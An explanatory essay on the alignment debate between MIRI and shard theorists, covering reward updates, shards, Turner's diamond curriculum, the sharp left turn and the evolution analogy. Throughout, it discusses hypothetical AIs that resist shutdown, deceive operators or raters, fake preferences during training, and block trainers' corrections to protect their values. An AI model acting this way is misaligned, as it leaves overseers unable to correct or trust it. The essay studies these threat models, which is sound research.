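# Can Reinforcement Give an AI Controllable Values? The Dispute Between MIRI and Shard Theory

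## What reinforcement does to a learner, according to shard theory

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a scoring procedure assigns the result a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that it more often does what scored well. Developers have used this training method to build programs that play board games and to turn raw language models into assistants. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether the same method could give an AI controllable values, meaning values that its trainers choose and that still govern its behaviour when it is much more capable.

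Much of this dispute has been between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who developed shard theory. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave an AI with proxy drives, which are learned motives that matched the objective during training but are not the same as it. They expect those drives to stop serving the trainers' purpose once the AI is capable enough. Pope and Turner answer that reward shapes values in ways people can understand and steer. In 2022 Pope was a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, and Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. The host of AXRP (2023), a podcast on alignment research, introduced shard theory as a perspective centred on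 what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

The exchange began in June 2022 with Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. Soares followed with *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), which introduced the "sharp left turn", his name for the point at which an AI's capabilities generalize far beyond training while its alignment does not. In July Pope, Turner and two colleagues started the essay series *Shard Theory* (2022), whose central essay, "The shard theory of human values", came out in September. Turner then described how one might train an AI to make diamonds in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), and Soares criticized the plan that October in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022). Pope rebutted MIRI's case twice the next spring,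 in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (21 March 2023) and *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (11 April 2023). In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares restated their position in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed it with hostility in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), but thought it came closer than anything else to a canonical statement of the view.

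"Controllable" covers two separate questions. The first is whether trainers can install a value they have chosen. The second is whether that value keeps governing the AI as it grows more capable, meets situations unlike those in training (a distribution shift), and begins to examine and revise its own motives (reflection). MIRI's usual example of failure is human evolution. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, meaning success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives, yet people do not explicitly pursue it. Yudkowsky concludes that even hard training on an exact objective does not necessarily give the learner that objective.

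### Reward as a change to the policy

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that the common description of a reinforcement learner as trying to get reward misdescribes how reinforcement works. Training produces a policy, a mapping from situations to actions. In the policy gradient methods he discusses, such as REINFORCE and PPO, reward helps set the size and direction of a change to the policy after it has acted. The policy need not represent reward or have it as a goal.

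A very small case makes this concrete. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, A and B. It holds one score for each, called a logit, and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function: the probability of an action is *e* raised to its logit, divided by the sum of that quantity over both actions. Both logits start at 0, so each action has probability 0.50. The policy happens to take A and gets a reward of 1. REINFORCE then changes the logit of each action $b$ by

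$$\Delta z_b = \alpha R \,(\mathbf{1}[b = A] - \pi(b))$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $R$ is the reward, $\pi(b)$ is the probability of action $b$ before the update, and $\mathbf{1}[b = A]$ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the other. At a learning rate of 0.5, the logit of A moves by 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.25, and the logit of B by 0.5 × 1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25. The gap between them is now 0.5, which puts the probability of A at $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or about 0.62.

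The new policy consists of the numbers 0.25 and −0.25, and neither refers to reward. Reward was only a multiplier on the update. A reward of 2 at a learning rate of 0.25 would have given the same policy, a reward of 0 would have changed nothing, and a reward of −1 would have lowered the probability of A to about 0.38. The example shows that the update rule does not by itself make a learner want reward, but it can't show what a large network would come to want, because a policy this small can't represent the concept of reward.

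For large networks, Turner can only argue about what is likely. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. He thinks the most direct way to train one is to strengthen thoughts about reward that were already steering the agent when the reward arrived. But somebody out for pizza is mostly thinking about friends, the shop and the slice, so those thoughts get stronger. Similarly, a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin has been acting on its recognition of trash. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has little reason to press it and some reason not to, since pressing it would turn the robot into an agent that no longer cares about trash.

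One rejoinder is that training selects for policies that earn reward, and so for policies that want it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selection for reward is also selection for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. That seems right, but it creates a difficulty for his own side, because the reward by itself does not determine which of these motives the agent picks up, and the wrong one would be a proxy drive in MIRI's sense. Convergence theorems, which guarantee an optimal policy under certain conditions, don't support the rejoinder either, because they assume far more exploration than any real learner could do. For a person, it would include crossing the world to try cocaine.

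The claim has limits, most of which Turner stated himself. He thought the main lessons would extend to systems that plan with a model of their environment, but he had looked at only a few such setups. He also expected agents to acquire some weaker, secondary desire for reward, and he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement starts from a pretrained language model. This last gap matters because his 2022 argument assumed that an agent would learn about reward only after it had come to care about other things, whereas a language model has read about reward before reinforcement begins. Turner has since dropped that assumption, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement won't by itself produce a reward optimizer.

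### From reward events to shards

Shard theory tries to explain which computations reward strengthens or weakens, and what values they develop into. Pope and Turner's basic unit is the shard, a learned influence on decisions that is active in some contexts and that past reward has strengthened. Their main essay is about people, and CHAI's short summary of it, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), uses the example of a friend's smile. The smile activates the brain's reward circuitry, which triggers credit assignment, the part of learning that identifies which computations led to a reward and should change. Credit assignment then strengthens thoughts such as "hang out with this friend" or "tell a joke". The result is a shard that favours the friendship in situations like those that led to the smile.

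*Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022), by a member of the research group Team Shard, follows the process from birth. On this account, the cortex starts out more or less random. The genome supplies simple reward circuits that can detect sugar on the tongue but not anything as abstract as friendship. The brain also learns concepts of the world by constantly predicting its own input. Eventually a baby gets a lollipop into its mouth, and the reward circuit fires. Credit assignment is crude at this stage. The overview suggests a rule that strengthens whatever was running over the last 30 seconds, minus what was running just before that. This strengthens a computation that reaches for bright red disks, which will fire again the next time the baby sees a lollipop. If crying brings lollipops closer, the crying and the reaching link up into a larger shard. Random twitches are strengthened too, but they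 don't lead to reward reliably enough to grow.

Real situations mix many tasks, so a young learner picks up many proxies for reward, each tied to its own circumstances. Several shards are therefore often active at once and favour different plans. Shard theorists say that a shard "bids" for a plan when it makes the agent more likely to adopt it. Small shards are little more than reflexes, but large ones draw on the learner's model of the world. The overview describes these large shards as negotiating, because a plan can change which shards get strengthened later. For example, someone who dislikes their own egotism turns down an offer from a top law school because they expect life there to feed it. Most people avoid heroin, although they know how rewarding it is, because an addict's life would serve none of their other values. When someone alternates between binge drinking and carefully avoiding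 bars, their shards have not reached a workable bargain.

These cases fit the view that people act from motives that reward built, and they count against the view that people simply maximize reward. They are weaker evidence for shard theory in particular, since any psychology with several competing motives could explain them. The overview also notes that adults get better at learning from mistakes long after making them, with no fresh reward, which primitive reward circuits should not make possible. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) finds a similar gap, arguing that the theory's emphasis on context matches what psychologists know of conditioning but that the theory does not address top-down influences that may make value learning less local. Political attitudes are also partly heritable, which seems hard to square with a theory of learned values. Turner replies that genes can tune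 how a brain learns without encoding the values themselves.

Shard theory extrapolates from people to AI by treating an artificial network under reinforcement as the same kind of learner, with rewards set by developers instead of the genome. If that holds, a schedule of rewards affects values systematically, and trainers can learn how. Partial success would also be worthwhile, because an AI with some human-compatible shards among many strange ones would give weight to human interests when its shards bargained. Turner accepts that networks and brains differ in what they learn easily. The overview goes further and says that, on priors, the research program will probably not succeed.

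The theory's account of reflection raises a harder problem. When shards settle on a common rule, each shard constrains what the rule does in the contexts where that shard is active. According to the overview, the rule's behavior outside all of those contexts is undetermined. A much more capable AI would encounter a great many contexts where no shard is active.

### The diamond curriculum

Turner's diamond story is the most concrete example of how trainers would apply shard theory. It describes a reinforcement curriculum, an ordered series of tasks and rewards meant to build particular values. He chose diamonds to avoid the question of what people value while still testing whether training can aim an AI at something in the world. He notes that it is acceptable for this purpose that the AI in the story kills everyone.

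The agent begins as a large network that has learned to predict images and other data, so it should have a concept of diamonds before the first reward. It learns to move a robot body by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Trainers then reward it for approaching a diamond and penalize it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object that is not a diamond. They choose these cases so that "diamond" should be the only concept the network already uses that separates the rewarded approaches from the penalized ones. This training has to happen early, before the agent knows it is being trained and could fake its preferences.

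The tasks then get harder, and include walking to a diamond, winning simulated chess games and solving difficult mazes. The agent finishes each task near a diamond and gets a reward. Shards for chess and mazes grow too, but diamonds are present at every reward, so the diamond shard grows the most. The trainers also offer gambles. Taking two diamonds for certain brings a negative reward, and taking a 50% chance of five brings a positive one, which pushes the agent towards getting as many diamonds as it can. The agent also picks up other motives, including a strong one for power, because power helps with most tasks, and weaker ones for reward and human approval.

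Eventually the agent understands its own training well enough to predict that certain updates would make it care less about diamonds. Plans that allow those updates lead to fewer diamonds, so an agent that decides mainly by diamonds rejects them. Turner imagines it testing updates on sandboxed copies of itself and restoring a saved version if its values drift. The last step is what he calls a values handshake. Suppose one shard pulls the agent to go and look at a nearby diamond, while another pulls it towards 100 distant ones that it can acquire only if it acts soon. Fetching the distant ones first and looking afterwards satisfies both shards better, so both push the agent to rewrite itself to stop missing such chances. After enough of these bargains, it has a single stable set of preferences, with diamonds prominent in it.

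Turner added a correction in December 2022 saying that the story does not aim at a pure diamond maximizer. He thinks an agent that ends up valuing only one simple quantity is extremely hard to get and contrary to how values form. He wants an AI that makes many diamonds among other things and, by analogy, one that really helps people among other goals. He had already told Soares that he did not claim to have solved the maximization problem.

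The early steps concern installing a value, and researchers could test them on present systems by looking for the diamond concept inside the network. Keeping the value depends on the diamond shard dominating when reflection begins, because the agent then has a reason to protect it. Turner lists ways this condition could fail, such as the robot discovering that it is really a program spread across a server farm, so that being "near" a diamond no longer means what it did. A reader's comment under the diamond essay questions its reliance on early training. In very large networks each update is small, the reader suggests, so what a network learns first may have much less influence on what it learns later, unless the larger amounts of training data compensate.

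An agent that blocks changes to its values will also block its trainers' corrections, so it lacks corrigibility, the readiness to let operators correct it or shut it down. Under this plan, the trainers have to get the value right before the agent can defend it.

### Why the reward need not be right everywhere

Researchers commonly divide alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means that the training objective matches what the designers want, and inner alignment means that the trained system pursues that objective. This division suggests a strategy of writing an objective that remains correct however hard a superintelligent AI optimizes for it, then making the AI pursue exactly that objective. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner (2022) argues that the first step may be harder than alignment itself and is unnecessary.

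His first reason is that such an AI would care about the wrong thing. An agent that wants high scores from a diamond-counting procedure will look for inputs that fool the procedure, while an agent that wants diamonds has no reason to. Turner is 95% confident that such inputs exist for any real-world objective. His second reason is that, under the update rule, a reward affects the policy only when the agent receives it, so the scores a reward function would give to situations that never come up in training make no difference. Its scores late in training hardly matter either, because an AI smarter than its trainers could set its own learning rate to zero. A useful reward also need not describe the goal. A dog trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs starts by giving treats for lifting the front paws, even though that isn't the final behavior the trainer wants.

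Turner also uses people as evidence. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade is not maximizing the output of his reward circuitry, and Turner calls such values inner alignment failures with respect to that circuitry. He also cites a 1986 medical case of a woman who could stimulate her own thalamus through an electrode, and who did so for whole days, neglecting her family and hygiene. The human reward system is evidently unsafe to maximize, yet most people still end up with recognizably human values.

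This is a good argument against demanding a perfect reward function, but it doesn't make rewards easy to choose. In the diamond story, a few mistaken rewards, such as one that slightly strengthens turning around near walls, do little harm, but a consistent error during the months when values form would build the wrong shard. Trainers therefore need to know what a given reward will strengthen inside a given network. Turner himself says the bottleneck is predicting how outside signals become inner structure and how that structure generalizes. Earlier the same year, Yudkowsky had complained that nobody had a general way to put a particular inner property into a system or to check that it was there. Turner regards that as a research problem of fairly ordinary difficulty, with much of the relevant evidence available in today's networks.

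## Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect trained values to fail as AI becomes more capable

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training can make an AI behave well, but they doubt that the good behaviour will last once the AI is far more capable. Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI pursues an objective that the operators described in English, lets designated characters remove it from a game, refrains from strip-mining in Minecraft and answers moral dilemmas correctly, so the staff decide that alignment was easy. Then its abilities begin to extend far beyond its training, into fields like physics, bioengineering and psychology. Its training against wishful thinking still works in these fields, but its training to accept shutdown does not, and the AI starts avoiding shutdown and deceiving its operators where that helps.

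This is called the sharp left turn, and it does not require recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself smarter. Soares points out that people far outperform other animals even though they cannot redesign their own minds. In a later post, he separates the turn itself from the claims that alignment won't generalize as well as capability and that the turn will probably break alignment properties the system already has. Pope doubts that progress will be so abrupt. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he expects new capability methods to keep working with existing alignment methods after some ordinary engineering, as he thinks they mostly have so far.

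OpenMind could not simply have trained on the dangerous cases as well. Items 10 to 15 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of what he calls "lethalities", concern this problem. Operators can't let an AI try to kill people, observe the result and then correct it, so alignment has to carry over from safe training to dangerous use. A weak AI also has no real option of overpowering its creators, and he thinks training against toy versions of that choice would produce patches that break in a superintelligence. He expects a fast gain in capability to break many safeguards at about the same time. He would count any outcome with survivors as a success, and he thinks people could solve the problem given a century and unlimited retries.

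The case that alignment will not carry over rests on four premises:

1. Training an AI on an objective does not install that objective.
2. The world corrects an AI's false beliefs, but it does not correct goals that merely fit the training cases.
3. A capable AI has reasons to discard trained limits, such as accepting shutdown.
4. When the AI reflects on its proxy drives, they change in ways that its trainers cannot predict.

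### Premise 1: training does not install its objective

Premise 1 is lethality 16 on Yudkowsky's list. He bases it on human evolution and on his expectation that training will find motives that work well enough before it finds the intended one.

Yudkowsky thinks trainers would not be safe even if an AI did adopt the objective they trained it on. An AI can earn high ratings by deceiving or replacing its raters as well as by doing what they want (lethality 18). Human raters also make systematic errors, and an AI that learned to predict their ratings perfectly would learn those errors too (lethality 20). More generally, Yudkowsky knows of no way to give an AI goals about things in the world rather than about its own sense data and reward (lethality 19). For example, an AI whose goal is to make a webcam show the right picture could succeed even if everyone outside the frame died.

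Turner accepts that training an AI with reward need not make it care about reward, but he denies that this is a defect. In his reply to the list, he says he sees human values as the result of the same inner alignment failure, which has happened billions of times, once in every human life. He argues that an AI that cared mainly about reward would not care about people, so trainers should be glad if it comes to care about something else. He responds to lethality 19 that nobody knows how to make an AI care about its sense data or reward either, so Yudkowsky has no basis for treating that as the one result current methods can deliver.

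Both sides expect a trained AI to want something other than its training objective, and Turner agrees that nobody knows how to make a superintelligent agent reliably learn human-compatible values. They disagree about how well trainers could learn to predict what the AI will want instead.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, gives a reason to expect the wrong motives even on familiar tasks. An AI with humanlike empathy might spend part of its training wondering whether ten million calculus problems are a good use of its time. An AI with a stranger motive that let it concentrate entirely on the calculus would score better. An AI that flattered its raters might also score better than a sincere one. This reasoning assumes that training finds the higher-scoring motive, and Turner has argued that real learners explore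 too little to guarantee that. The assumption seems safe for flattery, though, because a language model will try it often, starting early in training.

### Premise 2: the world corrects beliefs but not goals

In Lethality 21, Yudkowsky argues that factual questions have close to a single answer. An AI with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and training then changes whatever produced them. But when a goal fits all the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere, training has no error to correct. Many different goals would also remain stable if an agent reflected on them, so reflection won't single out the intended one. In Lethality 22, he adds that capability has a fairly simple core, a common structure that explains why good reasoning works in so many fields, and that alignment has no equivalent.

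Soares describes capability as an attractor that AIs move towards from many starting points, because very different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking. Those lessons leave open what an AI uses its thinking for, and he argues that nothing comparable pulls AIs towards the goals their trainers want.

The Goodfire essay applies the same idea to a single agent. Suppose flawed data teach a model that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with the digit 2. When the model later simulates a suspension bridge in a storm, its results will be wrong, and it can trace the error to this habit and learn to ignore it. Now suppose flawed ratings teach the model to value both seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. It may well notice the second desire, but its response depends on what it already wants. It could drop the desire, drop the niceness,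 or merge the two into a new trait. A model that wanted to have the values its trainers intended would correct itself, but the trainers would first have to instill that desire.

Turner denies that alignment has any separate tendency not to generalize. He imagines a trainer who wants an AI to fill the future with bananas. The AI actually cares about fruit in general and only pretends to prefer bananas, and when it is strong enough, it kills everyone and makes a lot of fruit. Turner says the AI never had the value the trainer thought it had, so its alignment didn't change at that point, and the trainer should have used different rewards. If the AI comes to care mainly about bananas partway through training, he expects it to keep that value, because it will see that losing it would lead to fewer bananas and will steer its own training to prevent that.

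That last step assumes that the AI already values bananas themselves, not something similar, and that this value is strong enough to govern its choices about its own training. It also assumes that the AI understands its training well enough to see which updates would change its values, that it can influence those updates, and that its concept of a banana will survive whatever it later learns about the world. Turner does not present the argument as conclusive, and he says the main difficulty is still that training may instil the wrong values in the first place.

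The Goodfire essay and Turner both predict that a capable agent will correct itself towards what it already values. Such an agent would protect a love of fruit in general as reliably as a love of bananas. The disagreement over premise 2 is therefore about how accurately trainers can install a value before the agent begins to defend whatever values it has.

### Premise 3: a capable AI has reasons to discard trained limits

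Almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on. As Yudkowsky puts it in Lethality 23, "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead". Researchers at MIRI looked for a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to cause the shutdown itself, and did not find one. Yudkowsky compares training an AI to be corrigible, or to accept correction and shutdown, to taking a system that has learned the general rules of arithmetic and teaching it that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. The exception may hold on the training problems, but he thinks it will very probably break on new problems far from them.

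This also explains why parts of OpenMind's training failed while others lasted. Avoiding wishful thinking is useful whatever the AI wants, so that lesson became more secure as the AI grew more capable. The training to accept shutdown failed because being shut down would interfere with nearly everything the AI might want.

Shard theorists have less to say against this premise, and Turner's banana argument relies on a version of it, because his AI resists changes that would interfere with its goal. Pope replies that an AI can protect its limits too. Enough pain or starvation could make any person act badly, he says, but people don't want that to happen and take steps to avoid it. Similarly, an AI that wanted to keep its values would avoid inputs it knew could break them. He thinks this preference is far easier to train than immunity to every possible attack. His reply seems plausible for a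 limit that expresses something the AI values, such as a reluctance to hurt people. It is less convincing for shutdown, which would require the AI to stop pursuing its other values, and the agent in Turner's diamond story would refuse correction.

A commenter under Soares's post suggests that an AI could come close to mastering accurate thinking well before it comes close to mastering the determined pursuit of goals, even though each may have a common logical structure. The commenter imagines someone before the industrial revolution arguing that, because matter and energy are equivalent, people who could harness huge amounts of energy would soon create huge amounts of matter. The premise is true, but making matter takes far more energy than people can generate. If the two kinds of competence are similarly far apart, trainers could have AIs that do superhuman science and still accept shutdown,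 at least for a time.

### Premise 4: reflection changes proxy drives unpredictably

Turner's diamond plan is the best test of this premise, because Turner specifies which value the trainers want and how it is supposed to survive. Soares first objects that the plan won't produce a general intelligence. If all the training is about diamonds, he argues, the result is an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. If the trainers add tasks that require real thought, the rewards will also strengthen goals related to understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He also expects the AI to develop values that resemble the intended one but differ from it, such as a liking for glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being close to diamonds.

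His third objection concerns what happens when the AI becomes smart enough to reflect on this collection of drives. Many human values operate only in a narrow range of situations. Most people could not bring themselves to murder a hundred thousand others one by one, but a person can still drop a nuclear bomb. Somebody who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care about distant people as much as nearby ones, or to care about everyone as little as they care about distant people. The stronger motive also doesn't always prevail on reflection. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet decide after thinking it over that the unease matters more. Soares therefore sees no reason for the diamond-maker to settle on diamonds, and he expects its final drives to favour filling the universe with something else.

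Turner replies that winning at chess and solving hard mazes already require thought. He adds that experts are often good at spotting the factors that matter in a decision but bad at weighing them, so simple formulas using the same information outperform them. Reinforcement might similarly let an AI outperform people using skills it copied from them. He agrees that other shards will form, and that failing to form the diamond shard properly is one of the main ways the plan could go wrong. But he asks why a liking for glitter should replace the liking for diamonds when the two could coexist.

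On reflection, Turner repeats the argument from his diamond story that an agent which decides mainly by diamonds would reject new preferences that yield fewer of them. He says the mocking example shows a motive losing to other strong motives that directly oppose it, whereas a diamond shard and a staple shard would only compete for resources. A compromise could therefore serve both, for instance by using each comet for the product it suits best. Turner still calls Soares's worry legitimate.

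His answer depends on the diamond shard being strong when the agent settles its preferences, which Soares doubts. One commenter on the exchange thinks that shards for doing science or seeking power would have an advantage then, because they are closer to the planning used in reflection. The commenter says that people plan around a craving for ice cream, but few would include it among their considered values. Another suggests that reflection is a situation like any other, so trainers could make the AI reflect and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. Experiments could then test premise 4 by measuring how much a value learned in mazes influences an AI when it thinks about itself. Trainers would also need to tell a sincere conclusion from one that the AI gives for the reward.

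Charlie Steiner makes a different objection in *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023), first titled "Shard theory alignment requires magic", where "magic" means steps that nobody yet knows how to do. If the training tasks are too simple, an AI meant to learn human values can succeed without taking people into account at all. If the tasks get harder too quickly, it may pick up habits that are only better than none. Steiner compares this to learning chess by repeatedly playing a far stronger program with a reward for each captured piece, which would teach a person to grab pieces and lose. Trainers would also have to decide whom the AI should be good to, over what timescale, and how to reward it in ethical dilemmas. An AI that starts reflecting too early locks in crude goals, while one that starts too late has already begun to exploit flaws in the reward.

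Turner answers that he had raised most of these questions himself. He also thinks it quite plausible that shard theory needs little further work, because values may form so robustly that the obvious training setups work. He says this could be true even if nobody is justified in believing it yet. Steiner asks how anyone would find out. Steiner argues that a method is only robust to some range of choices, and that trainers who don't understand the problem well will probably vary something outside that range. Steiner has the stronger argument about controllable values, because even if Turner's guess is right and the AI turns out well, its trainers would not know beforehand which values they were giving it. Another commenter, who favours shard theory, replies that almost any human-friendly values would be enough to prevent extinction, which is all Yudkowsky asks for.

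### Strawberries, and whether alignment generalizes further

Yudkowsky's standard example of what an alignment method should achieve is an AI that puts two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then does nothing else. Soares explains that copying the cells would show that the AI is capable, making strawberries and not something else would show that its trainers can direct it, and stopping would show that it is corrigible or understands very well what people mean by doing nothing.

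Pope objects that nobody could raise a child to care only about duplicating one strawberry. A method that could produce such a goal would have to work differently from the only process known to produce human values, and it might not exist. He also argues that deep learning instils a tendency roughly in proportion to how much data demonstrates it. Many examples show people following instructions or acting on human values, but essentially none show people duplicating strawberries. He would train an AI on these broad aims and then direct it to the strawberry problem, with people supervising the research. He does not want a method that works equally well for every goal, since somebody could use it to make an AI obsessed with paperclips. This is a strong objection to the strawberry task as a test of installing values. It does less to answer the part about stopping, because OpenMind already had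 plentiful examples of obedience.

Beren Millidge goes further in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), arguing that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about, just as checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. The part of a training setup that scores an AI's outputs is often a small addition to the main network, and it works well enough. Language models also learn a good deal about human values from text, because people constantly discuss their values. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and usually do fine, but uncertainty about how to achieve something is much harder to handle. Young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they can get it, and Millidge thinks few adult problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones.

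Most of this concerns whether an AI can recognize what people value, not whether it will act on that knowledge. Soares already grants that it can, since OpenMind's AI answers moral questions correctly in his scenario. Millidge acknowledges that he does not fully understand how to instil values in an agent that combines planning with learned habits, and that an AI optimizing directly against a weaker judge could find the judge's blind spots. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) later reported that training one model on documents meant to promote alignment affected its behaviour in situations close to that training, but not in more realistic chat and agent tests.

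Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), traces the disagreement to different assumptions about how independently AIs will work. A person can oppose making a super-plague without knowing how to make one, so preferences can extend well beyond a person's abilities. As long as people take part in every step of a discovery, they can also say what they want done with it. Byrnes expects that AIs will eventually do what human science has done over centuries, generating ideas, keeping the ones that hold up and building on them, but with no person involved. Each round would give the AI options and concepts that did not exist when people trained it. Experiments and logic would keep correcting its beliefs, but nothing would similarly correct its motives. Byrnes is pessimistic overall, but he regards this process as neither safe by default nor doomed, and thinks that whether good motives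 would survive it depends on how people build and train the AI.

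## Whether human evolution is evidence about AI training

Yudkowsky's main evidence that training an AI on an objective does not make the AI pursue it is a single case, human evolution. People use contraception, although natural selection favoured genetic fitness throughout their ancestry, and they love ice cream, which their ancestors never encountered. Yudkowsky and Soares also infer from human history that capability can increase suddenly, because people went from stone tools to Moon landings with little further change to their brains. Neither conclusion implies the other, because an AI that pursued proxies for its training objective could improve gradually, and an AI that improved suddenly could keep the values it had.

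### Ice cream and the divergence of goals

Pope thinks the inference about goals confuses two levels of learning. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, he divides every learning system into three:

| Level | In people | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores learned information and habits | Connectome (the brain's wiring) | Weights |
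| Applies them to the current situation | Activations of neurons | Activations of the network |

Evolution selects genomes. It has very little direct effect on what people learn during their lives, because children do not inherit what their parents learned. AI developers change the equivalent of that learning directly, because every training update changes the model's weights.

Pope therefore treats ancestral and modern people as two training runs, since ancestral brains learned in a world of gazelles and modern brains learned in a world with ice cream. Alignment researchers mostly worry about a single system that behaves well in training and badly after release. Two systems that learned from different data will usually differ more than one system does across two situations, so Pope expects the evolution analogy to make AI look less predictable than it is. He adds that nobody in the ancestral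 environment had the concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not select for reward circuits that made people value it. An AI, however, will presumably have a concept of human values while its trainers are still shaping its motives.

Pope explains why people like ice cream using only ordinary reinforcement. Ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children, so evolution built reward circuits that respond to those foods. When a modern person tries ice cream, the circuits fire, and the person becomes more inclined to eat it again. Food companies profit by designing products that trigger the circuits more strongly. The lesson for AI, as far as Pope can tell, is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". He does not call this easy, because developers often use learned reward functions and don't know exactly what those functions reward.

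A commenter asked whether Pope's argument amounted to "use the true reward function", which would restate the problem. The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky's complaint was that designers who can't predict results like a taste for ice cream will get them, and that he had never denied that reinforcement learning can explain that taste. Pope answered that he wasn't proposing a method, but denying that the example shows a learner generalizing badly, because the person eats ice cream during training and gets rewarded for it. The commenter accepted this and called the example an outer alignment problem instead.

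In other words, Pope is right about what kind of failure this is, but the failure remains, and trainers would still have to notice which actions their rewards favour. His distinction between training and deployment is also weaker if an AI keeps learning after release. Another commenter noted that developers would then have chosen a reward mechanism but not the individual rewards, which is roughly the position evolution was in.

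How much evolution resembles training also depends on how much of an adult's motivation the genes specify. Answering CuriousApe11 in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes says evolution mostly designs an algorithm that then learns within a lifetime. He contrasts this with the view of a school that includes the psychologist Steven Pinker and gives such learning less importance, and he places Yudkowsky and Soares nearer to that school. If they are right about the genes, selecting genomes is much more like training minds than Pope allows.

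Turner's reply to the list of lethalities compares AI training with one human life instead of with evolution. A comment in *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe* makes the same distinction. According to the comment, most attempts by evolution would miss human values, but the step from reward system to values is more relevant. A human life is closer to reinforcement learning than evolution is, but all humans have similar brains and reward circuits, so their lives give little indication of what a different reward would do to a different network. The same discussion raises the questions of how fragile the human process is and which parts trainers could safely leave out.

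In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they think empathy arose partly because a brain can model other people by reusing its own machinery. They argue that AI training lacks this source of empathy because gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights to improve its score, does not start with a humanlike brain.

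### Culture and the jump in capability

Pope's April 2023 post offers a cause for the human jump that he thinks is absent from AI development. Most animals lose nearly everything they have learned when they die, he says, whereas people pass some of it on through culture. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. That gives roughly 1.2 billion brain updates for each update evolution makes to the genome. If one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns enters lasting culture, then

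$$1.2 \times 10^9 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} \approx 100{,}000,$$

so culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

This result does not depend much on the update rate, since culture would still be about 6,000 times faster at one update every ten seconds. It depends more on the assumption that a brain update and a genetic update accumulate comparable amounts of useful information. Pope thinks a brain update probably accumulates more, but he does not measure either. He also picks the fraction of one ten-thousandth as a cautious guess. To get a sudden jump rather than just a fast process, he needs that fraction to have been close to zero before humans.

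Even if all that is true, the jump happened because each brain went through billions of steps of learning that were then lost when it died. AI developers use most of their computing power on a single large training run, so an AI has no comparable amount of lost learning to recover. Pope says that to repeat evolution's result, a developer would have to build a learner inside the training process whose objective ignores human values, give it about a billion times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a car company run by insane clowns who use landmines as hubcaps, and other manufacturers can learn nothing from that company's explosions.

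He still thinks AI could progress quickly in two ways. AIs could contribute to AI research, with progress accelerating sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also seek out training data that gives them new abilities, for instance by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects both to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, and easier to study in advance because researchers can experiment with early versions.

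The post won first prize in a contest run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which prompted Jan Kulveit to write *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023). Kulveit argues that other animals also pass on what they learn. Parents teach, offspring imitate, and beavers leave dams behind. In two regions of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when a monkey performs a hand action and when it sees another perform it. Kulveit takes this as a sign that primates could copy a great deal from their parents long before human culture began to grow rapidly. If so, the bottleneck Pope describes did not exist.

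Kulveit suggests that culture may instead have started a second evolutionary search, running across many brains at once. He imagines ancestors who could already copy plenty of information but lacked one particular 128-bit string, a magic spell that would raise their fitness by 50%. Such a species would be much more prone to sudden jumps. He doesn't claim this happened, and he is sceptical of strong conclusions from evolution in either direction. He objects that Pope's argument begins "if we understand the mechanism", when nobody understands it.

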